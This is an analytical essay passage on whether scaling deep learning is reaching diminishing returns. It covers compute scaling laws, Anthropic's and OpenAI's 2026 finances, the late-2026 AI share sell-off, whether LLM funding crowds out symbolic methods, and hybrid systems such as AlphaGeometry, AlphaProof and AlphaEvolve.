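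The $10 billion cost that Marcus quotes for the Claude 5.5 models comes from a social media post and is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including what it used to serve customers. Either the $10 billion is too high or it covers much besides the final training runs, such as salaries, failed experiments and work in the third quarter.

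None of these figures shows how much went towards reliability.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

The prediction error in scaling laws, called *loss*, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, which has an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

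A company whose computing power grew by 80% a year, about as fast as the four companies' capex in 2026, would need almost four years to multiply it by ten and almost 24 years to multiply it by a million. Toby Ord pointed out in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, that the scaling laws that persuaded companies to spend so much imply very poor returns, yet AI improved quickly as the spending grew.

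Thompson and colleagues had given a similar warning before ChatGPT existed. They began with a theoretical minimum for the computation needed. A large network usually has more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow along with the data. The computation needed for training grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, and therefore with the square of the amount of data. In statistical theory, error falls at best as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computation.

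They then went through 1,058 research papers to see how much computation real systems had used. With performance defined as one divided by the error, the computation for image recognition grew as roughly the ninth power of performance. The table compares this with their other results and with OpenAI's law.

| Task | Power of performance | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Best case in theory | 4 | 16 times |
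| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | about 210 times |
| Recognising images | 9 | 512 times |
| Predicting the next token (OpenAI, 2020) | 20 | about 1 million times |
| Detecting objects, finding names in text, translating | around 50 | about $10^{15}$ times |

The estimates are rough. For images, the 95% interval runs from the 7th power to nearly the 14th, or from 128 to about 15,000 times the computation. Few papers on the other tasks gave enough detail, so the researchers had to estimate computation from the hardware used, a method that puts the power for images at about 14. Computation explained 43% of the variation between image systems, which leaves plenty of room for better designs.

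A simulation in the same paper helps explain why deep learning is so expensive. Ten of 1,000 possible factors affected the result. A model that used only those ten needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model that used all 1,000 factors needed 1,500 examples, or 175 with a standard method for ignoring irrelevant factors. A third model relied on an expert who had got one of the ten factors wrong. It did better than both flexible models at first, but it stopped improving, and the flexible model that ignored irrelevant factors overtook it.

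Critics and defenders of deep learning can both use this result. Building in knowledge, as Marcus recommends, saves a great deal of data when the knowledge is right, but if it is slightly wrong, it limits performance however much data is added. Sutton makes a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson*.

The computation used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, mostly because researchers ran more chips for longer, so costs rose almost as fast. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a 2021 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Thompson and colleagues concluded that this couldn't continue. They estimated that cutting the error on a standard image test to 5% would cost $100 billion if the trend held. No one spent that much on an image classifier, but companies did later spend such sums on systems that can write code and answer questions as well as label photographs.

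### Better algorithms and cheaper models

Halving the loss may be the wrong target, because some of the loss comes from the text itself. Nobody can always predict the next word of a stranger's email, for example. DeepMind estimated in a 2022 paper that this unavoidable part was about 1.69 for its own training text. By that estimate, a model with a loss of 2.0 on that text could not reach 1.0, and a fall to 1.9 would remove about a third of the avoidable loss.

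A fall in loss that small can matter a lot. Under OpenAI's law, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes a little under three times the computation. The model then gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 22,000 times as high as before ($e^{100 \times 0.1}$). It predicts whole passages much better, although this doesn't guarantee that an agent will refund the right customer.

Marcus objects that falling loss doesn't show understanding. Slow progress on loss isn't good evidence of slow progress in general either, if OpenAI's figures are right that loss before further training barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that case, the scaling law also can't justify spending the next $100 billion, because the gains came largely from training methods that the law doesn't describe.

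Better algorithms also reduce the need for computation. Thompson and colleagues found that three years of improvement in algorithms was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would match a millionfold increase in 18 years. If computing power also grew by 80% a year, the two together would get there in about ten years. The researchers warned that algorithms might improve more slowly for the best systems, and that finding better ones might take more computing power.

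Prices give a more recent measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined providers' prices per token with the number of tokens models used on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

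By contrast, the price of running the newest and best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Newer models were often larger, and they wrote far more reasoning before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one of Chollet's puzzle tests when it ran o3 at its highest setting in 2024.

Both trends can be true because they concern different purchases. Suppose an airline pays $1 for an AI system to handle a complicated refund. A year later, the same work at the same accuracy should cost 10 to 20 cents, but an airline that always wants the best system available might pay between $3 and $18.

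Some of the improvement in test scores therefore came from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the science test constant, scores improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and coding, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive. The coding result has the weakest support because it rests on only 19 models. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest science scores, compared with 1.7 among those with the lowest.

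The study measured the price of achieving an average score, so it can't show whether reliability is getting cheaper at the same rate. But lower prices make it more affordable to generate several answers and choose one by vote, which should help with errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's figures are the best documented, because it had to file its accounts with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. This table uses the figures in Financial Express.

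| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | $13.44 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | $0.04 |

Headlines reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash accounting charge for investments that could turn into Anthropic shares. As the company's estimated value rose, so did the value of those investments, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss.

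International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* adds that revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined. This figure is less certain because Anthropic gave it to prospective investors and it doesn't appear in the public accounts.

Reports differ on how soon Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure. In two copies of the same Reuters story, The Korea Times gives the period as the "coming year" and Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives it as "coming years". The longer period is far more plausible for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions. International Business Times reports firm commitments of at least $265.6 billion up to June 2030, which is several times Anthropic's annual revenue.

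OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so most of its figures come from unnamed sources. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by *Hindustan Times*, OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Annualised revenue combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of customers' recent usage.

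Reuters couldn't confirm the *Journal*'s report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, but in October a Reuters source had also put the September figure at $50 billion. In late September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate.

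OpenAI's losses are harder to establish. 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*, cites one unnamed source as saying that the company's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. Since revenue grew by about half to $10 billion, this implies that OpenAI's total loss rose slightly even though its margin improved, from about $10 billion to $10.9 billion.

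The companies that own the data centres also report growing sales. Business Standard reports that in the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. Yet Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI companies spending their investors' money, so that portion isn't independent evidence that anyone outside the industry finds the technology worth its cost.

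OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, roughly an eighth of what the four large companies spent on capex. This comparison understates the returns, because a data centre earns money for years and many other companies sell AI services. But it shows how much revenue still has to grow.

Growing revenue is good evidence that the systems are useful, but weaker evidence that they are reliable. Much of the demand is for coding tools, whose output programmers can test before they use it. An airline that uses an assistant to draft replies for its clerks would look the same in Anthropic's accounts as one that lets the assistant answer customers without clerks.

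### What customers get for their money

Surveys of the companies that buy AI are less encouraging. In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

If agents were saving large amounts of work without supervision, that share should eventually rise. But the question allows only two answers, so a company whose profits rose by 0.1% last year and 5% this year would give the same answer both years. The figures also depend on managers' estimates.

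Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured output more directly by looking at software. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, they found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Unreliable code could explain the gap, because fixing a tool's mistakes also counts as coding activity. But the gap could appear even if the code were perfect. Suppose writing code takes up a share $s$ of the work of producing a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

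$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/2.8}.$$

This equals 1.3 when $s$ is about 36%. So if programmers spend a little over a third of their time writing code, and the rest on things like planning and waiting for approval, a perfectly reliable tool would produce about the same result. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which may not change when programmers release more software.

Marcus favours unreliability as the explanation. In a CNBC interview, he also cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains so far, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*. That result fits both his explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are slow to change how they work.

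To tell these explanations apart, companies would have to record how much time their staff spend checking and correcting AI output. If that used up most of the time saved, unreliability would be the main reason for the small returns. It would not be the main reason if staff rarely found mistakes but projects still waited weeks for a manager's signature.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors had begun to worry before November 2026. According to Business Standard, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value on 29 October after reporting their results. Shares in Google's parent company fell 13%, partly because people were reading AI summaries instead of clicking on search results. A week later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 index of large US companies had fallen 4.4% after voters in the midterm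 elections backed limits on data centres. Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia on 12 November made the losses worse.

In February 2025, Marcus told readers to expect a "major correction, possibly soon". In *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), published four days after Huang resigned, he wrote that the bubble had probably burst. He repeated his argument that competition keeps AI companies from earning much, and added that companies without profits can't keep buying chips. He also said that Nvidia had kept its sales growing partly by financing its own customers, and that its new management was unlikely to keep doing so.

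Reuters' explanation, which The Straits Times carried, also cites Nvidia's financing but adds the scandal and the midterm elections. By then, Nvidia's shares traded at only about 12 times the annual profit that analysts expected, the lowest multiple since 2012, according to The Straits Times. Investors evidently doubted that Nvidia's profits would last, but those profits depend on chip sales, and only indirectly on how often AI systems make mistakes.

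The following weeks roughly tested how much Huang's departure had mattered. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and the shares made their biggest one-day percentage gain in 23 years. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, the gain added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, but much of that was lost within two days. The US central bank had raised interest rates and the government had proposed new tariffs. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG calls Huang's return a "sideshow" and blames higher interest rates, which make it harder to borrow money for data centres.

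Halpenny's explanation supports Marcus's warnings about financing, but not the claim that deep learning is a dead end. Marcus himself connects the two, blaming the bubble on both unsustainable economics and "technological dead ends", as Tom's Guide reports in *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*.

A crash would support that connection only if it were much more likely when the technology is a dead end than when it is sound. That seems doubtful, because railways, electricity and the internet all had bubbles. As the economics blogger Jared notes in *AI Bubble Update*, investors built more than customers were ready to pay for. Suppose someone starts at even odds that deep learning is a dead end, and thinks a crash has a 60% chance of happening if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't. A crash should then raise their estimate only to about 55%.

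The pattern of the losses also suggests that investors were worried about overbuilding. Jared quotes James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal*, who says that if a bubble burst, it was a small one in chips and data centres. Semiconductor companies had doubled in value before falling 43%, while Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company were still doing well. In the same month, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering ever.

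OpenAI's disappointing sales, reported in early December, are closer to a technical result, because the *Journal*'s sources blamed them largely on a poor reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2. When the news broke, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% in a day, although Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also mentions a report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. Customers may well have found GPT-6.2 unreliable, but a flaw shared by all deep learning models can't explain why OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in sales of coding tools, because Anthropic also builds its models with deep learning.

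A boom in share prices would be no better than a slump as evidence of deep learning's reliability. Anthropic's shares fell to just under $75 on 25 November, below their listing price of $83. By 3 December they had risen 60%, to about $120, without a matching improvement in Claude's reliability.

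## Whether money for deep learning helps or starves other methods

Even if LLMs turn out to be a dead end, the spending on them could help other methods, a benefit known as a spillover. It could also crowd those methods out by taking the chips, researchers and investors they need. Both can happen at once, and which effect is larger for a given method depends largely on how closely it resembles a neural network.

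### Chips

Deep learning itself benefited from money that companies had spent developing graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. The main chip in an ordinary computer, the central processing unit (CPU), works through complicated instructions a few at a time. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, or matrices, which a GPU can do in parallel. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

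Some methods that don't use neural networks now run on GPUs too. The best measurements come from linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints, such as a crew schedule that covers every flight within the limits on working hours. The classical methods take a long series of steps, each depending on the last. According to *cuPDLP.jl* (2023), companies such as Gurobi, which sells a leading solver, tried to speed up these methods with GPUs and failed.

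A different method worked. It starts with a trial plan and a penalty for breaking each constraint, then repeatedly adjusts both. Each adjustment multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers, which GPUs do well.

Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, report tests on 383 problems. On the 20 largest, the fastest GPU program was 22 times as fast as the original CPU version of the method and 8 times as fast as the best CPU version. On problems that Gurobi's software had already simplified, the GPU program took about as long on average as Gurobi's own best method when a moderately accurate answer was enough, but 3.6 times as long when the answer had to be very accurate. The GPU also cost far more than the CPU and could in theory do about 100 times as many calculations per second. In Gurobi's own tests, CPU programs still did better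 in most cases. The gains from GPUs are therefore largest for very big problems where an approximate answer is enough.

Probabilistic circuits also benefit from GPUs. These circuits are models made of sums and products that can calculate exact probabilities, which LLMs generally can't do. In *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) trained large ones 10 to 100 times as fast as earlier software, partly by using Tensor Cores, units Nvidia added to its GPUs for neural networks.

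Logic programs are harder to adapt to GPUs, but some have become much faster. Datalog is a language for rules such as "if A connects to B and B connects to C, then A connects to C". *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) uses GPUs to run Datalog programs that work with neural networks. Across eight applications, it was on average 5.3 times as fast as an earlier system that ran the rules on a CPU. But the benefit for a whole project can be much smaller. On one image task, total training time fell from 41 hours to 32.

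Satisfiability solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of logical conditions, are the hardest cases. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software. *TurboSAT* (2025) explains that the best solvers search one step at a time and learn from each contradiction, which leaves little for a GPU to do in parallel. *GaloisSAT* (2026) partly avoids this problem by having a GPU propose many partial solutions for a CPU to complete.

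| Method | Compared with | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 20 largest problems | Best CPU version of the same method | 8 times |
| Training probabilistic circuits | Earlier software | 10 to 100 times |
| Datalog with neural networks | Earlier system with rules on a CPU | 5.3 times on average |
| Satisfiability, when a solution exists | Leading solvers | Up to 8.4 times |
| Satisfiability, when none exists | Leading solvers | Up to 1.3 times |

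The last two rows differ because a solver can show that a problem has a solution by finding just one, so thousands of parallel guesses help. To show that there is no solution, it has to rule out every possibility. Proofs that software is safe usually need the second kind of result. For example, an airline that wants to guarantee that its refund program never pays a customer twice needs a proof that no request could cause a double payment. On these figures, the chips used for deep learning have helped least with this kind of guarantee, which deep learning also lacks.

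A chip designed for the purpose could do much better. *REASON* (2026) reports that its accelerator for systems that combine neural networks with logic was about 12 times as fast as an Nvidia RTX GPU on ten reasoning tasks. But Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years.

### Software, data and people

Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used Lisp and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules. Hooker notes that writing neural networks in them was cumbersome, so people working on networks had to write much of their own software. Today the best free tools are for neural networks, and some other methods can use them. Lu and Yang describe a linear-programming solver written in JAX, a Google library for machine learning. With JAX, the solver can work on many problems at once on several GPUs, and developers can train it together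 with a neural network. A program that mostly chooses between many different rules gains less from such a library.

Data collected for deep learning can be reused when the new method learns from the same kind of material. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested its circuits on standard text collections and on ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs that helped start the deep-learning boom. But the text that companies collected for LLMs is little use to LeCun's V-JEPA, which learns from video, and a system of hand-written rules needs few examples of any kind.

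LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is the clearest case of people moving from an established AI lab to work on an alternative to LLMs. Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that he led Meta's AI research laboratory for more than a decade, and that the company's chief executive and its head of world models also came from Meta. Meta still employed LeCun in 2022, when he introduced the design that underlies V-JEPA and that he now proposes as a replacement for LLMs.

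Some researchers also switch without following a famous colleague. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who started to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying LLMs. These examples show that people can switch, but they don't show how many do.

### Investment in alternatives

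AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company expects factories and hospitals to be among the first to use its world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said AMI Labs could not release a product in three months as a typical start-up can, because its work begins with fundamental research.

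Other companies working on world models have raised money too. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026, and General Intuition raised $134 million in October 2025. The boom in LLMs probably helped these companies raise money. Nvidia, which earns most of its revenue from AI data centres, has put some of its profit from LLMs into a company whose founder calls them a dead end.

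These investments are weaker evidence that investors will fund any alternative to deep learning. World models are usually neural networks, so the money is going to a different kind of deep learning. The label "world model" may also become less informative. LeBrun predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

A boom in one method can also damage the others when it ends. *AI Winter Sets In* describes two periods when funding for AI collapsed. In the 1970s, British agencies cut their support after a critical report by James Lighthill, and the US defence research agency Darpa ended a large programme on speech understanding. In the late 1980s, cheap personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran Lisp. If investors are disappointed enough by LLMs, world models could lose their funding too.

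### AI systems that help with research

LLMs could also help invent the method that replaces them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

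Both companies were describing research at laboratories that build LLMs, so their figures don't show how much the systems would help someone working on a different approach. An independent test suggests that AI systems still struggle with ideas and judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are too few for a general conclusion, but they fit METR's finding that none of the AI tests that models designed were useful.

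If agents are better at engineering than at choosing ideas, they will help most with alternatives that someone has already thought of. Biberstein and colleagues point out that an expert could write special GPU code for a particular logic program, but this takes specialised knowledge. A good coding agent might supply that knowledge cheaply, making it easier to try unusual methods on existing chips. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

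### How other methods lose out

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hardware once held neural networks back in this way. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs ran them poorly, and most of the special AI computers of the period were better suited to logic programs. Most researchers took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

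Hooker's example of a possible loser today is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, so testing it at a large scale is expensive. She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks might have disappointed researchers on any chip.

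*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could also lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and gradually refines it. But text-diffusion models are neural networks that, like transformers, depend on multiplying matrices, so current chips suit them fairly well. Satisfiability solvers are a better example of a method at a disadvantage, because the measurements show that some of their work gains little from GPUs.

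Chip companies have good reason to keep designing for deep learning. Hooker reports that a new chip is worth developing only if its use will last more than three years, and neural networks already have paying customers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence chip design by writing algorithms and software for new hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. This is most practical when a company already plans to make the chip, so it is less help to researchers whose methods need hardware that nobody intends to sell.

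Individual researchers face a similar problem. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even though it would be better if some of them kept developing an alternative. Someone who spends ten years on a backup gets little reward if nobody needs it, and if it is needed, most of the benefit goes to other people.

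François Chollet made the strongest claim of this kind in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. His reasons were that LLMs had drawn attention and effort away from everything else and that leading companies had stopped publishing their best research. Secrecy matters because unpublished discoveries can't help people working on other methods. But his estimate of the delay is a guess about what would have happened without ChatGPT, and he gave no data to test it.

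### What researchers write about

Publication records offer more direct evidence. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in abstracts from the AI section of a large online archive, up to November 2018. Several machine learning methods competed through the 1990s and 2000s, but after 2012 neural networks became far more common in the abstracts than methods such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines. Hao also found that the leading approach had changed almost every decade since the 1950s. Neural networks nearly disappeared between their periods of success, so a method can survive a long time with little support.

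Klinger and colleagues studied the same archive in more detail, using papers up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers and used a program to group words that tend to appear together into topics, 557 of which they kept. Then they calculated three measures of diversity, each in three versions. One, called Rao–Stirling diversity, is

$$\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same papers. The score is high when researchers spread their work evenly over very different topics.

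By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. A second measure, of how evenly papers were spread across topics, showed almost the same pattern, while the third levelled off earlier. The researchers repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic program and equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though diversity declined in some versions. The main result is that diversity stopped growing, so "narrowing" is a little strong.

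It is also an imperfect test of crowding out, because many of the topics are subjects such as medicine, law and advertising rather than methods. If everyone used neural networks but applied them to more subjects, diversity could rise while other methods disappeared. A simpler result in the same study is more relevant. Topics related to symbolic methods shrank as a share of AI research, and statistical methods outside deep learning shrank slightly.

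Klinger and colleagues also found that, in random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than other research on every measure. The evidence was weaker when they compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published. Of 18 estimates, 15 showed companies as less diverse, but only five were clearly different from zero. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the least diverse organisations.

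Papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others, even after the researchers adjusted for the papers' age and topic. Companies may therefore influence what other people study, but the researchers say their descriptive study can't show cause and effect. Their data also end more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so they don't cover the period when most of the money arrived.

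### More money but a smaller share

Suppose 100 researchers work on deep learning and 100 on other methods. Ten years later, 900 work on deep learning and 200 on other methods. The number working on other methods has doubled, but their share has fallen from 50% to 18%. If these were the only two topics and the distance between them were 1, Rao–Stirling diversity would fall from 0.50 to 0.30. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that such relative measures may understate the range of ideas that a growing field explores.

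Funding shows the same contrast. *AI Winter Sets In* reports that venture investors put $9.3 billion into all AI start-ups in 2018. AMI Labs and World Labs together raised $2 billion within two months in 2026, more than a fifth of that sum. But this is only about 0.3% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment that year. Start-up funding differs from capital expenditure, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large.

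Whether a method's total funding or its share of all funding matters more depends on what the method needs. A mathematician working on a new theory may need only a salary and an ordinary computer, so extra money helps even if others receive far more. A company that needs thousands of GPUs and experienced engineers has to compete for them with LLM developers, who can push up the price of both. A billion dollars may buy such a company less than it would have before the boom.

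LeCun's approach is well placed to benefit, because V-JEPA can use the same chips, programming tools and skills as an LLM. Linear programming and probabilistic circuits benefit less, and only after researchers have adapted them to the hardware. Programs that search step by step through logical possibilities benefit least. So the boom has probably done more for LeCun's remedy than for the symbolic part of Marcus's, although the neural networks in Marcus's hybrids would benefit too.

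To measure the net effect, researchers would need to classify papers, grants and jobs by method instead of by subject, and report both numbers and shares up to the present. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without the boom. To do that, they could compare university departments that lost several researchers to LLM companies with similar departments that didn't. If work on other methods fell in the first group, and the researchers who left didn't take it up elsewhere, that would be good evidence of crowding out. Evidence of spillover would be easier to collect, because researchers could survey people who publish on alternatives about where they trained, who pays for their chips and which software they would otherwise have had to write.

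## Whether systems that add tools and symbolic search count as deep learning

The boom may have helped symbolic methods more than counts of papers and start-ups suggest, because companies that build LLMs now use these methods in their own products. Many of the most dependable recent systems combine a neural network with exact methods, such as a proof checker, a search procedure or a program that runs code. Marcus calls these systems neurosymbolic and says they prove him right, but defenders of deep learning can call them neural networks with useful tools attached.

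### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. It works on a version of each problem written in a formal language. A symbolic engine applies a fixed list of rules, such as those about similar triangles, until it can deduce nothing more. If the theorem is among its deductions, the proof is complete.

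Deduction alone often can't prove a geometry theorem, because the proof needs a point that the problem doesn't mention. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that deduction can't add new objects to a diagram. So a language model suggests a point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the deduction engine tries again. The two take turns until the engine proves the theorem or time runs out.

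The language model learned to do this from the engine's deductions. A program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced everything it could about them, and another program traced each deduction back to the points it depended on. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that trained on about 300 million theorems that programs generated this way.

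A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, because the engine makes every deduction. The system's reliability therefore comes from the engine, and the language model's suggestions let it solve a wider range of problems.

The IMO set 45 geometry problems between 2000 and 2024. The researchers split some of these in two, which gave 50 formal problems. The table gives results for those 50 and for the 30 that earlier researchers used.

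| System | Solved of 30 | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, an LLM without the engine | 0 | 0 |
| First engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| Second engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| First engine with Wu's method | 21 | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

Wu's method is an older symbolic technique that turns geometry into algebra. In the original comparison with AlphaGeometry, it was reported to solve only ten of the 30 problems. But in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) describe a system with no neural network that solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. The neural network's advantage on those problems was therefore smaller than it first seemed.

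Both sides can also claim the credit for AlphaGeometry2's results. The engine solves 16 problems alone, so one could credit the language model with the other 26. But the language model couldn't write a complete proof alone, so one could also credit the engine with all 42. Both calculations are correct, which means that removing one part at a time can't divide the credit between the engine and the language model.

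Search mattered too. When the language model gave only its most likely suggestion, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine. Solving the rest required several models and a search through many sequences of suggestions.

Chervonyi and colleagues also had their language models write whole proofs, and found that most of the steps were valid. They suggest that such models could eventually work without symbolic tools, but say the tools will stay essential until models are faster and stop hallucinating. General LLMs soon did much better than o1, which had scored zero. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an LLM had solved five of that year's six IMO problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language. That supports the defenders of deep learning, although people had to check the proofs by reading them.

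### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, first used an LLM to turn about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof's neural network then proposed steps towards a proof, and Lean rejected any that broke the rules of logic. When the network completed a proof, training made it more likely to propose similar steps. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, because Lean can check a proof of any statement, whether or not it matches the original problem.

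At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) rated the combined result silver-medal standard. The result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while students get nine hours.

The reliability here comes from Lean, which isn't limited to geometry. The network makes the search practical, because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all.

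### Coding agents and AlphaEvolve

A coding agent works in a similar loop. The LLM lets the agent attempt almost any request in almost any programming language. The compiler and tests supply much of the agent's reliability by rejecting code that doesn't run or gives a wrong result. They are weaker checks than Lean, because code can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a collection of candidate programs, has an LLM alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually provides. High-scoring programs stay in the collection, and the cycle repeats.

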